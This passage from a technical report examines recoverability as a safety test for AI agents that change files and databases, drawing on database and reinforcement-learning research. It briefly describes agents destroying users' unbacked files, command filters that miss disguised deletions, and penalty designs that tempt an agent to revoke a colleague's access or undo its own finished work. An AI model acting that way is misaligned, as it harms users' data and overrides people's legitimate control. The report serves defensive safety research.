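# Recoverability as the test of a safe state for agents that change files and databases

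## What it means to call a state safe because it can be undone

Recoverability is a criterion for judging AI agents that edit files or run database commands. Under this criterion, the state an agent leaves behind is safe if someone can still restore an earlier state from it. Suppose a folder contains `report.txt`, which is under version control, and `notes.txt`, which exists nowhere else. Version control means that a program (here Git) stores every version of the report the user commits to it. An agent tidying the folder runs `rm report.txt` and then `rm notes.txt`, which deletes both files without an error. The user can get the report back by typing `git restore report.txt`, but the notes are lost permanently. According to the chapter *Undoing Things* in Git's manual, users can almost always recover what they have committed, whereas work they lose without ever committing it is "likely never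 to be seen again". For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access, and 40 percent of the harmful cases with a known outcome were beyond recovery.

### Agents, states and copies

A tool-using agent consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and a harness, a program that gives the model tools such as a file editor or a shell that runs any command. The user sets a task, the model writes a tool call in a fixed format, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. A session can run to hundreds of these rounds, and on a personal machine the agent usually has the user's own privileges. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems whose plans have observable side effects, such as file writes and sent messages.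 This report uses the word the same way, because a chatbot that only answers questions changes nothing that anyone might need to restore.

The terms for judging such systems come from control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A state is everything about the folder that matters at a given moment. An action is a single tool call. A policy is a rule that selects the next action based on what has happened so far. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model as an opaque policy that its owners replace every few months.

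The description of a state has to include any surviving copies of the files. After the two deletions, the visible listing is the same for both files, although only one of them can be recovered. Baheri and Wei reduced an agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, including whether the agent had obtained confirmation for a change. When they dropped the confirmation fact, they found with a statistical test on the logs that in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data, the next state depended on earlier history as well as on the present description. "File absent" has the same defect, because whether the file can be recovered depends on what happened earlier.

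Copies take several forms. A backup is a copy of the folder kept in a separate place, such as another disk, so that it survives if the original is lost. A snapshot records the folder's state at one moment, often on the same system and without duplicating files that have not changed since. It is quick to take, but a disk failure can destroy it along with the folder. A change log, or journal, lists changes in order, with enough detail to reverse them or to replay them up to a chosen point. Soft delete hides a file at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, as a recycle bin does. That waiting period is one kind of retention window, which is how long a system keeps a copy, log or deleted item before destroying it.

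### Safe actions and safe states

The safe set contains the states that count as safe under a chosen criterion, which here is recoverability. A state is recoverable if a named party can restore a chosen earlier state from it, within stated limits of loss, time and probability. The earlier state is called the home state, and the rule for getting back to it is the return policy, which for stored data is the restore procedure. The terms come from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which calls a learning robot's behaviour safe if it preserves, with a chosen probability, the ability to return home.

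"Safe" here means that the home state can be recovered, and it has little to do with the current condition of the files. The folder without `report.txt` is damaged, but it is safe because the file can be restored. If the agent instead deletes `.git`, the hidden directory in which Git stores its history, every visible file is intact and the user may notice nothing for weeks. But unless another copy exists, last week's versions are gone and the next mistake can't be undone. If the home state is last week's folder, the current folder is then already outside the safe set.

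For the same reason, no action is safe or unsafe by itself. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into classes and put deletion in two of them. Deletion is reversible as the exact inverse of creating a file, but deleting "unique data without backup" is irreversible. The difference is the state before the command. The definition that *POLAR* (2026) cites from classical planning also depends on that state, since an action is reversible under it if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. A workable rule is therefore that an action is safe in a given state if every state it can lead to is recoverable.

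The rule also shows how to make a dangerous action safe. If the agent copies `notes.txt` to a place it cannot erase and only then deletes the original, the deletion can be undone. Saving what a restore will need before changing the data is called capture. Capture must come first because, as *CoAgent* (2026) explains for a command that drops a whole database, the write destroys the information its inverse would need, and nothing can reconstruct it afterwards.

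A state can also break no rule now and still be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraints now from a smaller set C in which the system will stay. If x(t) is the state at time t, then x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for every t ≥ t₀. Control theorists call this property forward invariance, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines it for a system running under a given policy. For agents that change files, invariance means that an agent following the rules never leaves the safe set, even when it only waits.

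A recoverable state can become unrecoverable while an agent waits, because retention windows run out. A file in a 30-day bin can be restored on day 29 but is gone by day 31, even if nobody issues a command in between. A file can also be unrecoverable before it is erased. If the only copy is in a bin that empties at midnight, and the one administrator with access is on a plane until morning, the copy still exists but nobody can restore it in time.

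Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance is a property of the system and its controller together. A folder whose only backups are in `.git` may stay recoverable if the agent can't write to that directory, but if it can, the folder's contents alone don't guarantee that it will stay recoverable.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns data to its earlier state, to a stated level of exactness. Compensation is a further action that offsets an effect without restoring that state. Suppose the folder also holds `prices.csv`, and the agent writes a wrong price into it. Copying back the old version is restoration, and a byte-by-byte comparison can confirm it. But if a colleague has already invoiced a customer at the wrong price, restoring the file does not correct the invoice. The firm has to compensate by issuing a credit note.

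Database researchers worked out the difference long before there were agents of this kind. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting long-lived transactions, which tie up a database while they run, into a sequence of shorter ones. If the sequence breaks off partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explained why anyone would settle for less than restoration. Once other transactions have read a value and acted on it, putting the old value back is not enough. The system would have to cancel those transactions too, and then any that had relied on them. Compensation leaves the dependent work standing and repairs the mistake according to its meaning. Their example is a customer who returns goods. The shop may give a refund or store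 credit, but it may also have reordered stock from a supplier and added the customer to a mailing list, and shop policy decides whether to reverse those steps. The database ends in a consistent state, which need not be the one it would have reached without the sale. (The same paper uses "recoverable" in an older sense, about the order in which transactions commit. That sense plays no part here.)

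*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an agent to restore a state exactly: there is a full record of the prior state, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A change to `prices.csv` fails the last condition as soon as the invoice goes out. Even when no outsider is involved, it can be unclear whether a state has been restored. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table in a small SQLite database and then dropped it, the table disappeared, but if it had used automatic numbering, an empty internal bookkeeping table stayed behind. Whether this counts as restoration depends on the level of exactness chosen beforehand.

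Compensation is harder to verify because someone has to accept the result. Researchers disagree, for example, about sending an email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, and *CoAgent* also treats external mail as impossible to reverse. The researchers agree that a sent email cannot be taken back, but disagree about whether a correction is good enough, which depends on what the message contained and who read it. The recoverability test therefore counts only restoration. A state whose best available remedy is a refund or an apology is not recoverable, although a refund may well be the right thing to offer.

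### Forbidden commands and forbidden outcomes

Most harnesses ship with a different safeguard, a list of forbidden or suspect commands. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 default rules in one of them, VS Code Copilot, spread over about 5,600 lines of code. Whoever writes such a list has to anticipate every harmful command, and there are too many. An agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, and `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports, 52 involved filters that missed a command's actual effect. In the example folder, a rule against `rm` blocks both the harmless deletion of `report.txt` and the irreversible deletion of `notes.txt`, but it lets a Python script delete either file. Still, a list uses few resources, acts before the command runs, and can be written without knowing about the backups.

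A list of forbidden outcomes names bad states instead of commands, so it doesn't matter how a command is written. Baheri and Wei built a strong version, a filter that uses logs of normal operation to compute an upper limit on the probability that any agent behind it reaches a harmful state within one task. It blocks calls to keep that limit below a chosen threshold. They tested it in a small file-system sandbox they designed, with tools to read, write, delete, send and change permissions. Without the filter, the seven agents reached unsafe outcomes in 0 to 84.7 percent of episodes. With it, they reached none in 1,050 episodes, even though the harmful sequences had never appeared in the logs.

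That guarantee holds only if the engineers name the harmful states, choose the facts that describe a state, and list everything each call can return. For the folder, somebody would have to list "`notes.txt` is missing" as a harmful state before the agent starts, and do the same for every other file whose loss would matter. Checking the list at each step is not enough either. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that failure can already be unavoidable from a state that has not yet failed.

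Testing whether a state is recoverable doesn't require a list of possible harms. Avoiding such a list was part of the motivation for *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which sought to discourage disruption without explicitly penalizing each possible disruption. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends a similar shift for language models, from classifying individual outputs as allowed or disallowed to specifying a region in which the system must remain. The recoverability test does require a home state, an inventory of the copies, and knowledge of who can use them and how long they last, all in advance. An administrator can usually look up these facts about storage, which is much easier than predicting everything an agent might do.

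Recoverability does not measure the size of a loss, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes of reachability in general, so losing the only copy of a scratch file fails the test just as losing ten years of family photographs does. The test also misses harm that leaves the data unchanged, such as when an agent reads a private key and sends it to a stranger. A forbidden-outcome rule covers that case better, so the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built makes changes undoable and also places access rules on sensitive files.

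The two approaches can also use the same methods. Losing every usable copy of the home state is itself a forbidden outcome, and a single entry of this kind could replace the long list of files. A filter like Baheri and Wei's could in principle work with that entry, because they already assume that a system cannot leave a harmful state.

### Four questions

A claim that a state is recoverable can be checked only once the person making it has stated what they would restore, who would do it, until when it would be possible, and how likely the restoration is to succeed. The table gives these details for three deleted files.

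| | `report.txt`, committed to Git | `budget.xlsx`, in a 30-day bin | `notes.txt`, no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what? | The last committed version | The file as it stood at deletion | Nothing available |
| By whom? | Anyone who can run Git in the folder | Whoever has access to the bin | Nobody |
| Until when? | As long as `.git` survives | The end of day 30 | Already too late |
| How surely? | Almost always | Unknown until someone tries | No chance |

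A claim that a state is recoverable must specify what loss the owner will accept. If the user added a page to `report.txt` after the last commit and saved it only to disk, `git restore` brings back the report without that page. The claim must also account for legitimate changes that people make after the agent's mistake, because a careless restore would erase them.

Who can recover a state depends more on permissions than on skill. An agent may be allowed to delete a file but not to read the backup, so the administrator can recover the state but the agent can't. Without knowing who can recover a state, readers can't tell whether recovery will take a minute or have to wait until someone returns from holiday.

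The deadline for undoing a change has to allow for the detection delay, the time between a harmful change and its discovery. A bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days doesn't help if the user discovers the mistake on day 40. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83 percent and only later in 10 percent.

Stating how surely a state can be undone requires a probability, and Git's "almost always" is not one. Trials can provide an estimate, but it takes many of them. Baheri and Wei point out that zero failures in 150 episodes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The same arithmetic applies to independent restore drills under similar conditions, so a single successful restore of a folder is much weaker evidence.

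## The criterion in reinforcement learning

A learning robot must try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some of them may leave it stuck or broken. Moldovan and Abbeel asked how a robot could explore and still be able to return to where it started.

### Return with a chosen probability

They describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. It is ergodic if the robot can get from any state to any other by following some policy, which means it can eventually recover from any mistake. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed ergodicity and steered the robot towards states it had rarely visited. The assumption fails when a helicopter crashes or a folder loses its only copy of `notes.txt`, because no later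 action can restore the earlier state.

Requiring a certain return would rule out nearly everything, since even a careful flight carries a small chance of a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a probability δ, the safety level. They call an outbound policy πₒ δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

E_β [ E_{s₀,πₒ} [ E_{S_T,πᵣ} [ B ] ] ] ≥ δ

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example folder |
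|---|---|---|
| s₀ | The home state | The folder before the session |
| πₒ | The outbound policy, which the agent follows while it works | The agent's way of choosing tool calls |
| T | The recall time, when someone ends the outing | The moment the user presses stop |
| S_T | The state at the recall time | The folder and its copies at that moment |
| πᵣ | The return policy | The restore procedure |
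| B | 1 if the return policy reaches s₀, otherwise 0 | Whether the restore works |
| β | The belief: how probable each possible version of the world is | What the administrator knows about the backups |
| E | An average, weighted by probability | The same |
| δ | The lowest acceptable probability of return | The owner's requirement |

The innermost term of the formula is the probability that the agent reaches home by following the return policy from the state it is in when recalled. The formula then averages this probability over all the states the agent might be in at the recall, and over all the versions of the world that the agent considers possible. The result must be at least δ.

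Moldovan and Abbeel let the recall come at random. At each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that the outing ends, so with γ = 0.999, the value in their Mars experiment, it lasts about 1,000 steps on average. Because the recall is random, the agent can't count on having time to repair damage before it comes. The formula sets no deadline for the return, because B is 1 however long the return takes. They also mention a stricter version that requires return within a set number of steps, which is closer to what the owner of a database needs.

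### A hard check and an easier one

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow. They proved this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle is a list of clauses with three options each, such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means finding true or false values that satisfy every clause. For each clause, the way home passes through one of three states, each standing for one option, and the agent can leave that state only if its option is true. The agent doesn't know the values, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

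The difficulty comes from unknown facts that affect several steps at once. A lost encryption key, for instance, rules out every recovery route that uses an encrypted backup.

Replacing the agent's belief with a single average world can overstate the chance of recovery. Suppose the only way home leads over a ledge, and the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the ledge is low enough to climb. The probability of getting home is 0.8, because a ledge that is too high on the first attempt is still too high on the tenth. In the average world, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can keep trying. The probability v of getting home then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 1. The same error can arise with a backup that may be corrupt, because if it is, running the restore again doesn't help.

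Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average world but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure. If P(s,a,s′) is the unknown chance that action a leads from s to s′, and p(s,a,s′) is its average under the belief, the penalty is

σ(s,a) = Σ_{s′} E_β [ min(0, P(s,a,s′) − p(s,a,s′)) ]

The correction σ is zero where there is no uncertainty and negative elsewhere. For the ledge, the two possible outcomes of an attempt (getting up, staying below) contribute −0.16 each, so σ = −0.32. The equation becomes v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6. This is below the true 0.8, consistent with Moldovan and Abbeel's proof that the corrected value never exceeds the real probability of return. It overstates the chance of failure by a factor of two, giving 0.4 instead of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor in their grid worlds.

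With this bound, planning splits into two standard problems. A program first finds the return policy with the highest corrected value from every state. It then finds the outbound policy that discovers the most while keeping the corrected return probability at δ or above. Any policy that meets this constraint is δ-safe, but the constraint also excludes some δ-safe policies.

### Grid worlds and Mars

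In the first experiment, the agent explored a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5 and could see a square's height only from a neighbouring square. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. An explorer without the safety constraint, adapted from the standard R-MAX algorithm, got stuck on its third move in one of these grids. The constrained explorer at first refused to move south-east because it knew of no path back, but it treated the move as safe once it had seen more of the map. In another grid, a step to the east had an 80 percent chance of leaving a way back. The agent avoided that step with δ = 1, although there was more to discover in that direction, but took it with a lower δ.

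The second experiment simulated a rover on a real stretch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater was a trap. The authors measured discovery by how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
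| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained runs, the rover discovered more when the requirement was looser, and δ = 1 was impossible on this terrain. A constraint of 0.98 applied to the uncorrected average world did as badly as no constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure per level, without a spread, so the size of the gaps between the rows is less reliable than their order.

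### Can a state be safe at all?

Moldovan and Abbeel object to defining safety by a set of safe states, as the recoverability test does. In their example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state B. The first gets home with probability 0.8, and the second always ends in a trap. Calling B safe permits the second policy, and calling it unsafe forbids the first. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, because it depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits.

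The same problem arises with files. Suppose an agent repeatedly overwrites a file and restores it from a backup, and each restore has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing permanently. The state after each overwrite passes a test that requires a 99.9 percent chance of recovery, but over 1,000 rounds the chance of losing the file is about 63 percent.

One possible answer is to include in the state how much risk the agent has already taken. Suppose δ = 0.8, which leaves a risk budget of 0.2, and each trip through B carries an independent 10 percent risk of the trap. State B then becomes three states, with a remaining budget of 0.2, 0.1 or 0. The agent may make two trips, after which its chance of being able to get home is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A third trip would lower that chance to 0.73, and the rule forbids it because no budget remains. Adding up the risks is cautious because the chance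 of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

This only partly answers the objection. Before any of the budget is spent, the safe and unsafe policies are still in the same state and take the same first action. Calling that state safe means only that the agent can still stay within its budget, and something has to stop it from overspending later. The safe set therefore needs a rule that keeps the agent inside it, a property that control theory calls invariance. The objection holds against a list of acceptable folder contents, but not against a safe set whose states include enough history and whose rule is enforced by some mechanism.

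Adding history to the state makes it larger, because it must record how much risk the agent has already taken, what it has learned about the routes back, and how much time remains before any temporary copies expire. The exact check is still NP-hard, because the added history removes none of the uncertainty that the proof relies on.

### A way back that the agent can't identify

Another of Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples has two possible worlds, each with probability 0.5. From state B, the way home leads through U in one world and through L in the other. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which it is, so they judge it unsafe to go to B.

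The weaker of the two readings requires only that each possible world have some return policy that works there, and both worlds here do. The δ-safe condition requires a single return policy, chosen in advance, that works well on average over all the worlds. If the agent cannot undo a wrong turn, any such policy succeeds only half the time.

Suppose an administrator has two snapshots of a database, one of them damaged, and restoring either one erases the other. A good snapshot exists, but an administrator who can't tell them apart has only a 50 percent chance of recovery. If both snapshots can be opened without changing anything, the administrator can open both and then restore the sound one, a procedure that works whichever one is damaged. Anyone who claims that a state is recoverable therefore has to name a procedure that someone can follow with what they know.

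### Computing the states that can return

When the effects of every action are known, one can work backwards from the safe states to find every state from which the agent can return to them. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) do this with two operators in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Here f(s,a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s.

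Reachability starts from a set S and adds every state that one action can produce from it:

R_reach(S) = S ∪ { s : s = f(s′,a) for some s′ in S and some action a }

Returnability starts from a target set G and adds every state in a permitted set S from which one action leads into G:

R_ret(S, G) = G ∪ { s in S : f(s,a) is in G for some action a }

Applying the second operator repeatedly finds longer routes, and once the set stops growing it contains every state with a way back through permitted states. Consider `budget.xlsx`, leaving aside the 30-day limit on its bin:

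| State | Condition of the file | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| H | In its place (the home state) | H, A |
| A | In the bin | B, D |
| B | In a holding folder, with the wrong permissions | C |
| C | In the holding folder, with the right permissions | H |
| D | Gone, because someone emptied the bin | D |

With all five states permitted and G = {H}, the first application of R_ret gives {H, C}, because only C leads directly to H. The second gives {H, B, C}, and the third gives {H, A, B, C}. The fourth adds no states, so D, the dead end, never enters the set.

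Turchetta and colleagues let an agent enter a state only if the state is permitted and the agent can both reach it and return from it. Starting from {H}, the set of states that meet these conditions grows to {H, A}, then {H, A, B}, then {H, A, B, C}. The set never includes D, although the agent could reach it from A in one step.

Every state on the path back to H must be permitted. If the agent has no right to change permissions, C is excluded, which removes the only path back to H, so R_ret returns only {H}. Deleting the file would lead to state A, where the file is intact in the bin but the agent can't restore it to how it was. The operators give a different result for an administrator who has the right to change permissions.

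Turchetta and colleagues assumed that the effects of their rover's moves were known but the steepness of the ground was not. They estimated steepness with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from nearby measurements, with a margin of error. On a simulated Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, their algorithm explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable ground in 525 rounds. A version without the returnability check soon reached a place with no safe way out, and one that checked returnability but ignored steepness went into the crater.

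The safety proof requires cautious settings. The experiment used looser ones, which aimed at safety in each round separately, so its result is evidence that the method works in practice but doesn't test the proof. The Gaussian process is also a poor fit for files. Neighbouring patches of ground usually have similar slopes, but one file in a folder can be backed up while another isn't.

### Learning to go home

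Often nobody can write down the effects of every action, so the agent has to learn from experience whether it can return to an earlier state. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies side by side. A forward policy learns the task, and a reset policy learns to bring the robot back to its starting condition. The reset policy's value function, Q_reset(s,a), estimates how well the reset will go if the robot takes action a in state s. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset succeeds.

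Before the robot takes a forward action, the program looks up the action's reset value. If the value is below a threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over instead. The authors call this an early abort. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the threshold and the robot can go further from home. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program marks the state as irreversible and requests a hard reset, in which a person puts everything back.

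Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in simulation. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 percent without increasing the time needed to solve the task. A robot arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach learned more slowly than one with a hard reset after each attempt, but it eventually did as well with half as many hard resets. A running figure that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and performed better in the end.

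Failure of the reset policy is weak evidence that no way back exists, since a better policy might succeed. The authors accept this limitation and treat N failures as a practical sign that the state is irreversible. Similarly, data may still be recoverable after a restore script crashes three times. The value estimates can also be wrong in states the robot has never seen, so the authors trained 20 value functions, each from a different random initialization. In most experiments, the robot aborted if the lowest of the 20 values fell below the threshold. With only one value function, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets.

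Later researchers kept the learned way back and further reduced the human help needed. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* has the agent practise from easier starting points first, and reports that this reduced interventions a thousandfold compared with resetting after every attempt. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier to predict whether the agent's current state is irreversible.

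### Inferring reversibility from the order of events

An agent can also estimate reversibility without learning a route home. If a vase is whole in the early part of every recording and broken in the later part, breaking it is probably irreversible. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turned this observation into a measure called precedence. For two states s and s′ that occur in the same run,

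ψ(s, s′) = E_{τ∼π} E [ 1{t′ > t} | s_t = s, s_{t′} = s′ ]

Here τ is a run produced by policy π, t and t′ are times at which the run visits s and s′, and 1{t′ > t} equals 1 if the visit to s′ is later. So ψ(s, s′) is the probability that s′ comes after s. A value near 1 suggests the agent can't go back from s′ to s. A value near 0.5 means the two states are about equally likely to occur in either order.

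To score an action, Grinsztajn and colleagues average ψ(s′, s), the probability that the original state s occurs again after s′, over the states s′ that the action can lead to. They call this average the empirical reversibility, φ̄, and prove that it is at least half the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy. If φ̄ is 0.05, the agent returns with probability at most 0.1.

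That result applies to one policy, while the recoverability test depends on whether any policy could return. Grinsztajn and colleagues cover this case too, provided the agent takes every action in every state with a probability greater than some ρ. If φ̄ is then below ρᴷ/2, no sequence of K steps is sure to undo the action. This threshold shrinks exponentially as K grows. For an agent that picks one of four actions at random 10 percent of the time, ρ is 0.025, and φ̄ must be below about 8 in a million to rule out a guaranteed three-step return.

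A neural network learns, without human labels, to predict which of two observations came first, using shuffled pairs taken a limited time apart. Its predictions are used to estimate whether an action is reversible. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward for moves that look irreversible, so a large enough reward can still justify one. Reversibility-aware control rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is too low and draws another.

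Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the control method on a cart that must balance a pole. They trained the estimator on random runs that lasted 20 steps on average, then used it to filter the actions of an agent that otherwise acted at random. With a suitable threshold, the filtered agent kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely, while two standard learning algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In a world where walking on grass ruins it, an agent with the filter learned its task without ruining any, though more slowly. An agent using the exploration method solved all 1,000 levels in a set of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes and easily gets them stuck. The estimator had to judge pushes in these puzzles, including one that takes at least 17 moves to undo.

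Precedence measures what agents did, which can differ from what they could have done. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the classifier will learn that order as a rule even if going back is easy. To reduce this problem, they rely on agents that keep changing and act partly at random. A file agent that deletes its temporary files at the end of every session and never restores one would make deletion look irreversible, however good the backups are. If the observations leave out the backups, the classifier can't distinguish a deletion with a backup from one without.

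### Undoing the move instead of predicting it

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, make four criticisms of precedence. The classifier can overfit to the behavior of one policy, as the method's inventors had warned. Its fixed time window misses returns to an earlier state that take longer, and a single threshold for the whole world is too coarse. The method also can't undo a bad move once the agent has made it.

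Their replacement keeps a table Φ(s,a) with an entry for each action in each state. After an action, the program waits up to K steps to see whether the agent comes back to s, records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it doesn't, and updates the entry:

Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

With a small α, the entry gradually approaches the fraction of times the agent returned. The agent loses some reward for actions with a low Φ. Separately, if an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the program puts the agent back in its previous state.

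In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the average number of falls per attempt dropped from 2.2 to 0.004 over 100,000 attempts. In a simulated taxi, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs fell from 110 to 0.07 per attempt, while the share of successful deliveries decreased from 99.4 to 98.5 percent. Sorstkins and colleagues then removed the parts of their method one at a time.

| Method | Average reward, cliff | Average reward, taxi |
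|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty alone | −427.5 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback alone | −174.9 | −551.8 |
| Full method | −179.8 | −567.1 |

Rollback alone did slightly better than the full method, and the reversibility penalty alone did worse than ordinary learning. This counts against the penalty in these two worlds. It is not a test of the original precedence classifier, because the penalty in these trials came from the new table Φ. (Anyone implementing precedence should also take the formula from Grinsztajn and colleagues, since *Learning to Undo* restates it with the two states in the opposite order.)

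The cliff world is also an odd place to study irreversible actions, because an agent that falls only loses 100 points and returns to the start, from which it can get back to where it was. The program also checks the result of a move before deciding whether to roll it back, so it probably undid at least some of the missing falls.

The rollback needs a saved earlier state to return to. The authors acknowledge that a simulated grid provides one easily and a real system may not. For an agent that edits files, the saved state is the backup, so the success of rollback in these trials is a reason to back up the data before each change. The trials don't show how to check whether a usable copy exists.

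### Reachability compared with what

All of these methods check whether the agent can get back to a particular state. Related research measures how many future possibilities an action closes off, in order to prevent side effects. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes side effects as disruptions that the agent's objective did not require. Her example is a robot that carries boxes and breaks a vase it could have gone around.

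*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* splits the penalty for side effects into a baseline state, with which to compare the present one, and a measure of the deviation between them. Relative reachability is such a measure. With s for the current state, s′ for the baseline and n for the number of states, it is

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_x max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from state s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if a route exists and 0 otherwise. A discounted version gives lower values to longer routes. The penalty counts only decreases in reachability, so making other states easier to reach doesn't offset them.

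In the graph for `budget.xlsx`, the baseline is H, where the file is in its place, and the agent can reach all five states from there. From A, where the file is in the bin, it can still reach all five, so the simple penalty is 0. From D it can reach only D, so it has lost four of the five states and the penalty is 0.8.

The choice of baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research by DeepMind's safety researchers, compares three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the current step (stepwise inaction).

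A penalty measured from the starting state, which seems the natural choice because it is home in the recoverability test, can penalize the agent for other people's actions. If a colleague who has every right to empty the bin does so, the starting state becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized as if it had emptied the bin itself. It can avoid the penalty by stopping her, for example by revoking her access. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* identifies this incentive to prevent irreversible changes by others as a flaw in earlier penalties.

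The inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If the colleague would have emptied the bin anyway, the file is gone in both states, and the agent is not penalized. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own assigned work. Suppose a user asks it to move old projects to a slow archive. A discounted measure keeps penalizing the agent because the files now take longer to reach than if they had never moved. Once the agent has received its reward for the task, it can reduce the penalty by moving them back.

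Under stepwise inaction, each comparison starts from the situation the agent has already created, so the agent has no reason to reverse finished work. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent schedules a job that will delete a directory at midnight. The penalty for scheduling it is small or zero because the agent could still cancel the job. At midnight the directory disappears whether or not the agent acts at that moment, so the comparison shows no difference and adds no penalty.

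*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* takes a similar approach, rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks achievable. A baseline policy, such as doing nothing, filters out the tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The paper contains a proof that this removes the incentive to interfere, but only for worlds without chance events.

If an agent's home state is this morning's database, and the agent must always be able to return to it, then erasing a customer's records at her legitimate request counts as damage, even when a colleague does it at noon. The owner can prevent this by deciding whose changes should update the home state. The recoverability test also needs far less computation than relative reachability, because it checks one target state instead of all of them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the computation needed to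 naively estimate every reachability grows with the square of the number of states. Five states make 25 pairs, but a folder of 100 files, each present or absent, has about 10³⁰ states.

### What learning can't supply for stored data

The learned methods depend on many failures. The simulated runner could fall off its cliff repeatedly because someone could always reset the simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues state that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. On a live database, the agent would have to lose data permanently to learn the same lesson. If a backup existed, the data could be restored, so the agent would not learn from that loss that the state was unrecoverable.

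Permanent deletions are also rare in ordinary logs. If one command in 10,000 destroys the last copy of something, a log of 50,000 commands contains about five examples. A classifier that labels every command as reversible would be right 99.99 percent of the time and miss all five. Grinsztajn and colleagues got accurate estimates in Sokoban, where irreversible moves are also a small minority, but their agent could play as many games as it needed. Restores are rare too, because people seldom need them, so the order of events in a log is weak evidence of whether a restore would have worked.

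Engineers can let an agent wreck disposable copies of the system thousands of times, and it will learn what the commands do. That knowledge carries over to the real system because the commands are the same, but the agent can't learn from the copies facts specific to the real server, such as whether last night's database backup finished or whether the agent's account can delete that backup. An administrator who knows these facts can draw the graph by hand, as with `budget.xlsx`, and can estimate δ from restore tests instead of from the agent's own accidents.

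## Defining a recoverable state for stored data

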